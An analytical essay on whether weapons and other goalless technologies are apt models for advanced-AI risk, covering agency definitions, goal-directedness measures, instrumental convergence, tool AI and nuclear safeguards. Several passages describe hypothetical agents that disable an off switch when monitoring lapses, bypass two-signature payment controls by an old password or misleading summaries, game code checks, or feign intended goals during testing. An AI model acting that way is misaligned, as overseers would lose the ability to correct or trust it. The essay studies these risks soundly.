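# Are weapons and other technologies without goals good models for the risks of advanced AI?

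## What the comparison with weapons claims

People who argue about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it with an older technology, usually nuclear weapons but sometimes guns, knives, cars or electricity. None of these technologies has goals. A knife does harm when somebody stabs with it or slips, so efforts to reduce stabbings focus on the people who carry knives. Comparing AI with these technologies implies that its dangers are also determined by who has it and what they do with it. Some AI systems now carry out long tasks with little human direction, and people disagree about whether this is true of them.

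Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian who wrote *Sapiens*, thinks AI differs from weapons because it can make decisions. "An atom bomb could not decide who to bomb; AI can," he told Edwards (2024) in *Humankind's Comparative Advantage*, an interview for the International Monetary Fund's magazine. He made the same point about knives at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. A person decides whether to use a knife to cut salad or commit murder, he said, but AI is a knife that can make that decision by itself. Digital Watch transcribed the speech in *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026).

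The comparison combines several claims. One is that knives and bombs are "dumb tools" because they cannot process information or decide independently, as Harari writes in a passage of his book *Nexus* that appears in India Today NE's *Yuval Noah Harari Exposes Power and AI Nexus*. Another concerns invention, since no bomb has ever designed its successor. At Davos he added a much stronger claim, that AI agents have shown in the last four years that they can acquire "the will to survive", and that anything with such a will learns to lie. He cited no experiment for this, and said in the same speech that there is no evidence that AIs feel anything. These claims need separate evidence, because a drone could pick its own target without having any drive to avoid being switched off.

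Harari had made an earlier version of his claim on the television programme *The Daily Show*, and Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School and visiting fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, answered it in *AI is not an agent* (2025). Margaryan describes three ways of framing AI, as a competitor that displaces people, a collaborator that shares agency with them, or a tool that serves purposes they supply, and she defends the third. She says an agent acts with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity, and that machines currently cannot. Roughly, these terms mean that an agent plans, means what it does, corrects its own conduct and examines its own motives. She also objects to talk of machine agency because it draws attention away from the people who design and control the machines.

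Much of this disagreement is about what counts as an agent. A drone that selects a target from camera images is an agent by Harari's standard and a tool by Margaryan's, but it is equally dangerous either way. Margaryan's standard is demanding, and the essay offers no test by which a machine could meet it, while Harari's is so loose that a thermostat nearly meets it, since it takes in information and turns on the boiler without human approval. Margaryan's point that a firm selling the drone should not be able to shift responsibility onto it holds under either standard. But half of her thesis is a recommendation that AI *should* stay under human control, and someone can fully accept that while doubting that present systems are under control.

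Whether someone accepts the comparison also doesn't show whether they worry about AI. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers, writes that the risk of AI is "essentially like the risk of any powerful technology". He meant this as a reason to take the risk seriously, as governments did when they limited the production of military-grade nuclear material by treaty. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford University, contrasts AI with weapons to reassure people. He told Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, that nuclear and biological war are real threats to human existence, but he put extinction through AI in the same category as aliens landing tomorrow. Even Harari borrows from ordinary machines. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for a bookseller, he insists that AI is not a tool and then complains that its makers are pressing the accelerator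 before they have learned to use the brakes. These statements are consistent because he uses the car to illustrate the order in which safety work ought to come, and for that purpose it hardly matters that a car has no plans.

### How engineers make a learned system

Harari's looser standard can separate AI from thermostats only if we also consider how AI systems are made. Engineers design a bomb part by part, choosing each component for a function and recording that function in drawings. When the bomb doesn't work as expected, they can look for the part or calculation that was wrong. Bombs have surprised their designers too, but engineers can still use the design to explain what happened.

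A large language model, the kind of system behind most current chatbots, starts as a network of billions of adjustable numbers set more or less at random. A training program gives it a stretch of text and has it predict what comes next. The program compares the prediction with the real text, then changes every number slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Nobody writes in rules of grammar or facts of chemistry. Later, developers have the model answer questions and attempt tasks. Human raters, other models or automatic checks score the results, and a similar procedure adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. To turn the model into an AI agent, developers connect it to software tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model can then work for hours, issuing a command, receiving the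 result and issuing another.

Engineers choose the data, the scoring and the shape of the network, but the model's behaviour comes from the adjustment of the network's numbers during training. Researchers can partly interpret the finished numbers, but they mostly learn what a model does by running it, and their tests can cover only some of the situations it will meet. How a learned system behaves in the other situations is called *generalisation*. Training rewards results, and different inner procedures can produce the same results. If developers reward a model whenever its code passes a set of checks, it may learn to write correct code, or it may learn to do whatever makes the checks pass. As long as writing correct code is the only way to pass, the developers cannot tell from the scores which of these the model has learned.

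Harari compares this to raising a child. He said in London in 2025, as reported in Infobae's *El mayor experimento social de la historia* (2025), that an AI copies what its makers do and ignores what they tell it, so executives who lie cannot teach their systems honesty. He is right that models learn much of their behavior from examples. But if he means that a model watches its makers as a child watches its parents, he is wrong. It learns from the text and scores they give it, and a dishonest executive could in principle pay for honest data. He also said that a system whose every action people could anticipate would by definition not be AI. This makes unpredictability part of the definition of AI, although predictability differs from system to system and developers can measure it.

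However, training alone does not make a system an agent. Engineers train spam filters in much the same way, and a filter will sometimes handle an unusual message oddly, but nobody thinks it has goals. Learning explains why a system's makers may fail to foresee its behaviour, but it does not establish whether that behaviour is directed at a goal.

### Tools, agents and goals

A *tool* is a device that serves the aims of whoever uses it, as a hammer does. An *agent* is a system that selects actions according to the outcomes they lead to. The two categories overlap. A chess program that looks several moves ahead and plays the move with the best prospects is an agent, and its owner may also use it as a tool to improve her game. The product name "AI agent" means only that a model takes many steps with software. Whether the product is an agent as defined here depends on how it picks those steps,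 and philosophers have more exact definitions for deciding that.

*Misuse* is harm that a person intentionally causes with a technology, as when a fraudster has a language model write letters in the style of his victim's bank. An *accident* is harm that nobody intends and that comes from a fault, an error or an unforeseen interaction, as when a hospital program drops a decimal point and a patient gets ten times the dose. *Misalignment* is when a system acts towards ends that its developer and user did not intend. The standard example, which Eden takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a superintelligent machine whose well-meaning programmers give it the top goal of making paperclips, and which turns the Earth into paperclip factories. The machine has no malice towards anyone, and Eden describes the danger as indifference. The thought experiment shows that a disaster could happen without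 anyone intending harm and with every part working properly, but it is not evidence of how likely such a disaster is.

A defender of the weapons comparison can reply that the paperclip case is an accident, and in a sense it is, because the programmers made a mistake. But if a dropped decimal point causes an overdose, correcting the chart prevents another, whereas the paperclip machine, if it works as the story describes, would resist correction. Weapons provide plenty of experience with misuse and accidents, but it is much less clear whether they provide any with misalignment.

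The concept of misalignment relies on the idea of an *intrinsic goal*, which can mean either a goal located in the machine rather than in its user, or a goal pursued for its own sake rather than as a step towards something else. The paperclip machine's goal of getting steel is intrinsic only in the first sense, because the machine pursues steel in order to make paperclips. That does not make a person who stands between it and the steel any safer, so location matters more for questions of risk. A system has a goal of its own, in the useful sense, when its own workings steer towards an aim and that aim explains what it does across changed circumstances. The system does not need feelings or a will to survive to have such a goal.

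### When a likeness supports a conclusion

The psychologist Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds between different sets of things, and notes that it encourages people to carry inferences from one set to the other. This makes comparisons both useful and risky. For example, someone who accepts that AI is like a bomb is already partly persuaded that it needs treaties and inspectors, before anyone has argued for them.

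Philosophers of science have worked out when to trust such an inference. In a 1966 book, Mary Hesse listed the features of the two cases in side-by-side columns and asked how the rows matched. Known likenesses form the *positive analogy*, known differences form the *negative analogy*, and features of the familiar case that nobody has yet checked in the new one form the *neutral analogy*. The terms go back to John Maynard Keynes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). The neutral features matter most, because people use a comparison to predict how those will turn out. Niels Bohr's model of the atom matched hydrogen well, but when physicists applied it to atoms with more than one electron, the neutral analogies proved negative, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

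In a comparison of nuclear weapons and AI, a positive row might record that both can give one state a military advantage over another. A 2015 open letter from AI researchers, which Eden quotes, provides a negative row by saying that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no costly or rare raw materials. No warhead works around the controls that people place on it. Whether an AI system would do so began as a neutral row, which evidence can make positive or negative.

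Adding up the rows cannot show which side is right, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments, but the fact that swans of one colour flock together is no reason to expect congruent lines in groups. Hesse therefore required a causal connection, in the familiar case, between the known likenesses and the feature to be carried over. She also ruled out comparisons in which an essential property of the familiar case is missing from the new one. The encyclopedia objects that what counts as essential depends on the use of the comparison. Paul Bartha's later account avoids this problem by starting from the particular argument. It requires a clear connection in the known case between the likenesses and the projected feature, and no critical difference in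 the new case that would break that connection.

Readers can therefore test the weapons comparison on a specific question by identifying the mechanism that produces the answer for weapons and checking whether it is also present in advanced AI. A comparison that passes is *apt* for that question but may be useless for another.

Good science does not always need to meet this test. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity and guessed correctly that pointed metal would attract both, although no known mechanism linked the twelve properties to this one. He offered the list as a reason to try the experiment, and an analogy without a mechanism can also justify experiments on AI. But it is a poor basis for deciding that a safeguard will work, because the safeguard may not get a real test until there is an emergency.

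### A worked example: the rule of two

Missile crews work under a rule that two people must act together to launch. The rule is meant to prevent a lone officer who is deranged, bribed or mistaken from firing a missile. It works because no one person can perform both actions, and two people seldom go wrong in the same way at the same moment. As an illustration, if one officer in a thousand would turn the key without a valid order, and the officers' failings are independent, both will do so in one case in a million. If the second officer always follows the first, the figure goes back to one in a thousand and the rule adds no protection.

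The rule also assumes that the missile does nothing on its own, which is too obvious for a manual to mention. The missile does not search for a launch circuit that needs only one key or tell the officers whether the order is genuine.

The same rule can apply to AI. Suppose a company fears that an employee will steal a model by copying the file that holds its trained numbers, so it requires two people to approve every copy. The comparison with weapons is apt here because the danger comes from one person, and the stored file is as inert as a missile in its silo. The comparison can also be apt for a running AI agent. Suppose an agent prepares payments for a firm, but the bank releases money only when two employees sign with devices that the agent cannot reach. However capable the agent is, it cannot move the money without both signatures.

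Small changes undo this. The agent might find the password to an older payment system that requires no signatures. If it selects actions by their outcomes and its task is to get the invoice paid, the older system is a quicker way to do that. Or the agent might write the summary that both employees read before they sign, in which case one misleading sentence can fool them both, and their errors are no longer independent. Harari makes a similar point about war in an interview reported by Antena 3's *Autorul „Sapiens” crede că AI va primi controlul sistemului financiar mondial*, where he says that people still pull the trigger while AI increasingly selects the targets. A firm could also save money by giving the second signature to another copy of the same model, which has the same training and quite possibly the same blind spots.

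None of these failures requires the agent to have a lasting goal of its own. A clumsy program with too many passwords could cause the first by chance, and the firm could then revoke the old password and expect the two signatures to work again. But if the agent keeps trying to get invoices paid when circumstances change, revoking the password closes only one route, and the firm has to consider what others the agent can find.

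## When a machine has a goal of its own, and whether AI needs one

Some weapons differ from each other in the way a clumsy program differs from a persistent agent. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) compared a gun with a torpedo. People use guns for definite purposes, they wrote, but nothing in the way a gun works aims at a goal, and a person can just as easily fire it at random. By contrast, they called a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful".

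The torpedo steers by *negative feedback*. Signals from the target show how far off course the torpedo is, and the steering works to reduce that error, so if the ship turns, the torpedo turns after it. A clock's hands move in an orderly way, but they don't work towards a final state. Rosenblueth and colleagues also mention a machine that is set to hit a lamp but cannot detect light. It will hit the lamp only if the lamp stays where it is, and roughly the same is true of a bullet and its target.

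The idea came out of war work. Wiener and Bigelow had tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think about systems that act to close the gap between the current state and an intended one. In a 1950 passage that *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, he and Rosenblueth imagine a car chasing a man to run him down. They ask what differs in the analysis if mechanical sensors and controls replace the human driver, a change that would make little difference to the man.

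Some weapons do have goals, at least in the sense that the goal is located in the machine, so anyone who compares AI with weapons needs to specify which weapons. The torpedo got its goal from its designers, but it is still dangerous to a ship it locks on to by mistake. It is manageable mainly because it has so few ways to pursue its goal. It has one kind of target and one way of reaching it, and it stops when its fuel runs out.

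The 1943 definition counts behaviour as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, which the three men admitted was too vague to be of much practical use. A gun doesn't meet the definition, but a thermostat does, because it compares the temperature with a setting and acts on the difference. A language model that writes a single answer gets no feedback from a goal while it writes. An AI agent gets a kind of feedback from the result of each command, but the definition gives no way to decide what goal the agent is directed to.

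### Prediction as a test for goals

In *True Believers* (1981), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a thing will do. The first is to work from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. The second is to assume that it will do what it was designed to do, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing what is inside it. The third, which he called the *intentional stance*, is to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively in this third way really does have beliefs and desires, and that there is nothing more to having them.

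Under the intentional stance, a thing counts as an agent only if attributing beliefs and desires to it improves our predictions of what it will do. Without this condition everything would seem to be an agent, a problem Dennett himself raised using the lectern in his lecture room. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The stance then correctly predicts that it will not move, but everybody knew that already, so the lectern does not count. A gun does not count either, because anyone who knows that pulling the trigger fires it learns nothing further from the idea that it wants to fire.

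Dennett considered the thermostat about the weakest example of a system with beliefs that anyone could take seriously. People who don't know how it works can predict its behavior by supposing that it wants the room warm, but an engineer can predict it without supposing this. He then imagined improving the thermostat so that it could see people shivering and knew enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It could also choose the boiler fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. The improved thermostat has many ways to warm the room, so it is much harder to predict what it will do next without referring to its goal.

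A language model's behavior is hard to predict from its design, because training, not a designer, produced the details. An engineer can better predict what a coding agent will do after its first fix fails by assuming it is trying to get the checks to pass than by studying its billions of parameters. On Dennett's view, being predictable in this way is enough for the agent to have goals, and whether it is conscious is a separate question. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes him as writing that some computers undeniably are intentional systems, whether or not any computer can be conscious or have thoughts.

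However, we can predict a system's behaviour successfully without knowing *which* goal it has, such as writing correct code or merely passing the checks. The stance may also attribute goals too generously, and *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter *unity condition*. An animal looks for food in many ways, triggered by different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers exactly those behaviours. They belong together because the animal thinks each one will get it food. A thermostat closes a switch in the same way every time, so one physical explanation covers all its behaviour, and there are no distinct behaviours for its "wish" for 65 degrees to unite. Under this condition, the payment agent would have a goal if it tried one route after another and only the unpaid invoice connected them.

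### Would it act differently if the world worked differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. Good results are therefore not enough to make something an agent. The paper gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops water very well without trying to, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

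In their worked example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square nine times out of ten and otherwise in the left. The floor is icy, so one time in four the mouse slips the opposite way to the one it intended. Heading right therefore gets it the cheese 70 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If the experimenters make the ice worse, so that the mouse slips three times out of four, heading right succeeds only 30 per cent of the time. A mouse that learns about the change will start heading left in order to end up on the right, while a mouse with a mere habit of going right will carry on as before.

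The thermostat fails this test. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep turning it on as the room gets colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say the same about most systems that learn from rewards, because the training process adapts to the effects of actions, while the finished system, whose parameters no longer change, generally does not.

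A gun together with its gunsmith also passes the test, so including the creation process does not by itself separate AI from weapons. AI differs in that its developers, unlike a gunsmith, may not know what they have changed by training it.

Language models are harder to classify. Their parameters stay fixed while people use them, which suggests that, like the thermostat, they aren't agents. But a model can also adapt through what it reads. If a user tells a coding agent that the delete command now only archives files, a capable one will choose another command when it needs to free up space. Kenton and colleagues note that experimenters can inform a human about such a change by telling them, and a user can do the same with a language model. Fixed parameters therefore don't prove that a language model isn't an agent, and researchers need experiments to find out how far a particular model adapts.

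### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), compares two ways of predicting a system's choices. One assumes that it picks at random. The other assumes that it pursues a particular goal with some degree of success and is otherwise as random as possible. The score is the advantage of the goal-based prediction:

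$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi^{*}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{*}(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here π is the system's actual behaviour, and U is the goal, written as a function that gives each outcome a value. D stands for each of the system's decisions, Pa<sub>D</sub> is the information relevant to that decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The goal-based predictions π* include one for every level of success the system could attain, and the formula uses whichever fits best. 𝔼 is an average over the system's actual behaviour.

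Take a mouse that can go towards some cheese or away from it, and goes towards it with probability p. The best goal-based prediction also gives "towards" a probability of p. With logarithms to base 2, which give an answer in bits, the formula reduces to 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). If the mouse chooses the cheese 50 per cent of the time, the score is 0. At 80 per cent the two logarithmic terms come to about −0.26 and −0.46, which leaves 0.28 bits. At 100 per cent both terms vanish and the mouse scores 1 bit, the most that a choice between two options allows. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so they report the last two scores as 0.19 and 0.69.)

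A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because the measure reflects how unlikely a result is to happen by accident, and consistent avoidance is as unlikely as consistent pursuit. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score. Longer tasks allow higher scores, however. Ten independent choices between two options allow up to 10 bits, so comparing raw scores from different tasks can mislead.

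The gun's score depends on which goal it is tested against. Suppose it points at the target half the time and at a bystander the other half, and somebody pulls the trigger every time. It fires in both cases, so the goal of hitting the target and sparing the bystander predicts its behaviour no better than chance, and it scores 0. But a reliable gun gets the top score for the goal of firing exactly when somebody pulls the trigger. A reliable thermostat gets the top score for keeping a room at its setting, since it turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. For a language model, MacDermott and colleagues warn against measuring goal-directedness towards its own text, because any system that always responds in the same way looks perfectly directed at its own outputs. A useful test has to measure goal-directedness towards something outside the model, such as whether a file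 still exists at the end of the task.

A high score also doesn't show that the researchers have found the right goal. In one of their experiments, a simulated agent had to reach a goal area while avoiding a cliff, and the researchers enlarged the area from one square to as many as four. As the task got easier, the score for the official goal fell, because more ways of behaving would have succeeded, so success was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for that goal. When they searched over possible goals instead of assuming the official one, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest squares in the area, so its behaviour fitted a narrower goal better than the one they had given it.

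A more serious problem for safety is that the score covers only the conditions in which researchers measured it. An aim that coincides with the system's real one in those conditions can predict its behaviour just as well there, but fail to predict it elsewhere. Low scores are not reassuring either, because the system may be pursuing something that nobody thought to measure.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Some of their counterexamples matter little. A mouse near a black hole ends up inside it whichever way it runs, so nobody can tell whether it wants to get there, but its goal also makes no difference to the outcome. A harder problem is deciding how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. They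 raise the same problem for a language model that might be trying to block administrators' access to its numbers. They also point out that the calculations quickly become impractical once two agents respond to each other.

Dennett anticipated part of this objection. He wrote that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that whether it succeeds is an objective fact. Many of the questions Rajcic and Søgaard ask about the mouse could be tested by experiment. Someone could swap the cheese for a new piece and see whether the mouse still goes for it. Likewise, an administrator needs to know whether the model would block access when it has a task to finish, or when the instructions forbid it, but doesn't need to settle what the model "really" wants. I don't think Rajcic and Søgaard's objection defeats such tests, but it counts heavily against any single score that would certify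 a system as having no goals.

### Why different goals can lead to the same means

Having a goal does not by itself make a machine dangerous, and a chess program wants only to win at chess. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that harmless goals are nevertheless not enough to make an AI system harmless. Sufficiently advanced systems, he wrote, will have "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. They include drives to model their own operation and to improve themselves. Bostrom later developed the idea into *instrumental convergence*, the claim that very different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. The argument needs four premises:

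1. The system selects actions according to the outcomes they lead to.
2. It can recognise that its success depends on its resources and on whether it keeps running.
3. For most of the goals it might have, more resources and more running time make success likelier.
4. Some available action would secure those means at a cost smaller than the benefit, and nothing in the system's goal counts against that action.

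If all four hold, the system has a reason to take the action, whatever its final goal is.

No technology without goals satisfies premise 1. Something like premise 3 is true of a gun, since more ammunition would let it hit more targets, but the gun does nothing to get more ammunition. The comparison with guns and bombs fails here. A homing torpedo arguably satisfies premise 1, since it corrects its course by the target's position, but it fails premise 2 because it cannot recognise that somebody might switch it off.

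Suppose an agent that arranges deliveries succeeds 90 per cent of the time if it keeps running, but there is a 10 per cent chance that its operators will shut it down before it finishes. Its overall chance of success is 81 per cent. Disabling the off switch at no risk would raise that to 90 per cent, so a system that ranks actions only by successful deliveries would disable it. The same reasoning applies to nearly any task. But if the operators catch a quarter of such attempts and shut the agent down when they do, tampering reduces its chance of success to 67.5 per cent, so it would leave the switch alone. Monitoring changes the agent's behaviour but not its goal, so the agent would again disable the switch if the monitoring lapsed.

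MacDermott and colleagues proved a related result about means and ends. If a system can affect a distant outcome only through some nearer condition, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards that condition as towards the outcome. For instance, if an agent can affect a firm's yearly profit only through one bank account, its behaviour will look at least as directed at the account as at the profit. Observers may then be unable to tell which is the means and which is the end. The theorem doesn't show that agents will seek power in general, which depends on whether the other premises hold.

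People whose goals look compatible can also conflict over the means to achieve them. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but the two people are rivals if there is too little energy for both projects. Grace, a researcher who founded the group AI Impacts, uses this story to explain an argument she mostly criticises.

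### Could advanced AI remain a tool?

If premise 1 is the difference between AI and a gun, one remedy is to build AI that does not satisfy it. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this case in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* in 2012. His model was Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to a driver, who decides whether to take it. A much more advanced "tool AI" could calculate which action would best achieve some result, then explain that action and the alternatives to a person, whereas an agent would carry the action out.

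A video site's recommendation system only displays suggestions, but Kenton and colleagues show how it can still influence its users in a goal-directed way. They examined a proposal to reward a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of real clicks, so that changing the user's opinions would not increase its reward. But developers commonly build the user model from past clicks. If they do, a change in how people react to the recommendations changes the predicted clicks, and the system adapts its behaviour in response. Google Maps has no incentive to influence drivers unless somebody rewards it for the routes they actually choose. So having a person make the final choice is not enough to make a system a tool, because that also depends partly on how its developers train it.

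Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed a different way to avoid a single powerful agent. In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, he argued that very capable AI could consist of many services, each doing a bounded task with bounded resources. One service might design a circuit and another might test it. People could still build agents out of these services, but they wouldn't need agents to get the benefits of very capable AI.

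However, a system made of harmless parts may not be harmless. In one common training set-up that Kenton and colleagues analyse, an *actor* chooses actions by following the advice of a *critic*, which is trained only to make its advice match the reward that follows. An analyst who models the critic as the only agent will conclude that the system is not trying to influence the world or its reward, but the actor and critic together are trying to do both. Drexler's proposal therefore depends on somebody examining how the services work together, which becomes harder as companies connect more of them.

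Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, was calling for explicitly non-agentic systems by 2023, and MacDermott and colleagues list Dennett as having done so before him. In 2025, Bengio and his co-authors proposed a design called "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with explicit estimates of uncertainty. The system would try to explain the world, not to please people or change anything. They also suggest using it as a guardrail that would estimate the probability that another system's proposed action causes harm and block the action if the risk is too high. This suggestion is an important concession because it assumes that other people will go on building agents.

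In a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that people have reasons to build agents rather than tools. One reason is economic, since having a person approve every action is slow and expensive. If an agent takes 200 steps over a task and somebody spends a minute checking each one, the checking alone takes more than three hours, and a competitor who skips it will finish first. Gwern also argued that agents will be better at learning and reasoning, because a system that chooses what to look at, try and compute can learn more from the same effort than one that passively takes what it gets.

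The economic part of the argument has held up well, since developers now sell models that work for hours with little supervision. But an economic incentive does not make the outcome inevitable. Governments can require human approval where mistakes would be serious, and in some jobs, such as diagnosis, a person has to see the answer anyway. Tool AI therefore looks achievable for particular uses, but it is much less likely that all advanced AI will take that form.

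### How strongly directed would these agents be?

Grace's main criticism is that competition may favour systems that pursue goals without favouring systems that pursue them relentlessly. Premise 4 is most convincing for a *utility maximiser*, a system that always does whatever best serves one consistent ranking of outcomes. No physical system fully does this, because the calculation is too large. Grace uses "pseudo-agent" for anything that pushes towards a goal without being a maximiser, including humans. She describes a range that starts with an ordinary thermostat, continues through one that also controls the windows, and ends with a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire.

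She places "weak pseudo-agents" near the thermostat's end of the range. She imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of reflexes, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It could reliably tidy a house without looking for strange new ways to tidy it, and it would have no reason to make itself more consistent. Similarly, a company's AI might make plans and forecasts like somebody trying to make Walmart profitable, but never consider manipulating everyone's brains, because that is not part of the pattern it follows.

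Grace also doubts that buyers want more extreme systems. If maximisers tend to cause trouble whenever their goals are slightly wrong, customers will pay for less extreme systems, just as employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to those who help the company succeed in ways nobody foresaw. She also doesn't think inconsistent systems will necessarily make themselves consistent. For example, a system might prefer apples to bananas, value bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears and prefer pears to apples. Its preferences are circular, and they stay circular if it notices a problem with oranges and decides to value them the same as pears.

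These are good objections to Omohundro's claim that drives will appear in advanced systems "of any design", but they are weaker against the narrower worry about agents that look for a way round an obstacle. A robot that runs on reflexes is safe because it does not find new routes, but finding new routes is much of what people pay an AI agent for. A coding agent that stopped at the first unfamiliar error would be of little use. Grace herself thinks that humans, who are far from being maximisers, are enough like them "to be alarming". She also expects the market to produce more agency than is good for society, because some of the harm will fall on people other than the buyer.

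One sign she gave that the sceptics were right is also less convincing now. In 2022 she wrote that demand might be mostly for systems like GPT or the image generator DALL-E, which transform an input without trying to bring anything about in the world. Companies have since worked hard to make language models take actions. That doesn't show that those models are strongly goal-directed, and she said in 2022 that the systems of the time were not the concern.

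Grace also argues that even if AI systems have goals, slightly wrong ones might not be catastrophic. People's values differ, and most people would not consider a future shaped by someone else's values a catastrophe. Systems that learn from examples also tend to avoid the gross omissions people make when they write rules from memory. Image models trained on photographs, for example, almost never leave the nose off a face, as a child drawing one might. Some goals are also easy to satisfy or concern only the near future, so they give a system little reason to gather resources without limit. The main exception, which Grace herself identifies, is a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goal until it is free to pursue another. Developers could learn very little about such a system's goal from its good behaviour in training.

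### Models as libraries, and agents on a short lead

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that large models resemble writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot for advice on a boundary dispute is consulting many people who have written about such disputes, through a new and rather unreliable kind of library. They think the whole debate starts from the wrong comparison, because large models are not primarily intelligent agents.

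The description of AI as a cultural technology fits the first stage of training well, when a model learns to predict human text. It fits less well once developers reward the model for completing tasks and let it issue commands. Human writing contains a great deal about how people pursue goals, so a model that can continue such writing can also produce the next step of a plan. If software carries out that step and returns the result, the cultural technology has become part of a system that selects actions. Comparing AI to markets and bureaucracies is also less reassuring than comparing it to print, because a bureaucracy can persist in a policy that none of its officials wants. Reformers then have to work out how to change its procedures, even if they are sure that it has no mind.

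In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus less on what AI is than on what people allow it to do. They distinguish a system's capability from its power over the world, and they think people can limit its power even as its capability grows. Auditors can examine its records, and engineers can give it only the permissions its task requires. Fail-safes can halt it when something goes wrong, as circuit breakers halt trading on a stock exchange. The two-signature rule for the payment agent is one such control.

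Narayanan and Kapoor also answer the paperclip example. They argue that a company will want to see a system perform reliably in less important decisions before trusting it with important ones, and that a machine that interprets its instructions so disastrously would fail there first. This is persuasive for systems that are careless or too literal, but much less so for Grace's exception, since a system that can tell a trial from real use could pass the trial because it knows it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that better testing can address. Experiments can check whether current models behave differently when tested.

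Limiting an agent's permissions is difficult because each new permission makes the agent more useful as well as harder to contain. An agent that manages a firm's servers, for example, needs the power to change them. Gwern's argument about competition therefore applies to permissions as well as to human approval. Narayanan and Kapoor expect poorly controlled systems to make too many errors to be worth buying, and they want regulation to strengthen the incentive to control them well. Without regulation, that incentive works only where the firm that loosens the controls also pays for the errors. If its agent breaks into another company's computers to finish a task, the firm may benefit while the other company pays for the repairs.

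## How weapons without motives have escaped control

People can also lose control of a device that has no goals, and some of the best-documented cases involve nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon must always work when the proper authority orders it and never go off otherwise, a requirement engineers call *always/never*. Sandia National Laboratories' *Always/Never*, which introduces a documentary about the American laboratory's own safety work, applies "never" to accidents, equipment failure, human mistakes and malice.

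The requirement that a weapon always work when ordered conflicts with the requirement that it never launch otherwise. A crew is more likely to mistakenly launch a weapon that is ready at a moment's notice, but an enemy is more likely to destroy or disable one that its owners keep disconnected and heavily safeguarded, as the Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* explains. Any lock added to prevent a mistaken launch can also fail and block one that has been ordered.

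*Permissive action links* are coded locks on nuclear weapons. The Eisenhower administration had shared weapons with NATO allies, and the Kennedy administration wanted more assurance that nobody could use them without the president's consent. Sandia's engineers responded with a lock that keeps the arming circuit open until somebody enters the right code. Later versions also disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. The rule that two people must act together guards against a rogue member of the crew. The coded lock also guards against a whole crew acting together, or anyone else who has the weapon but not the code.

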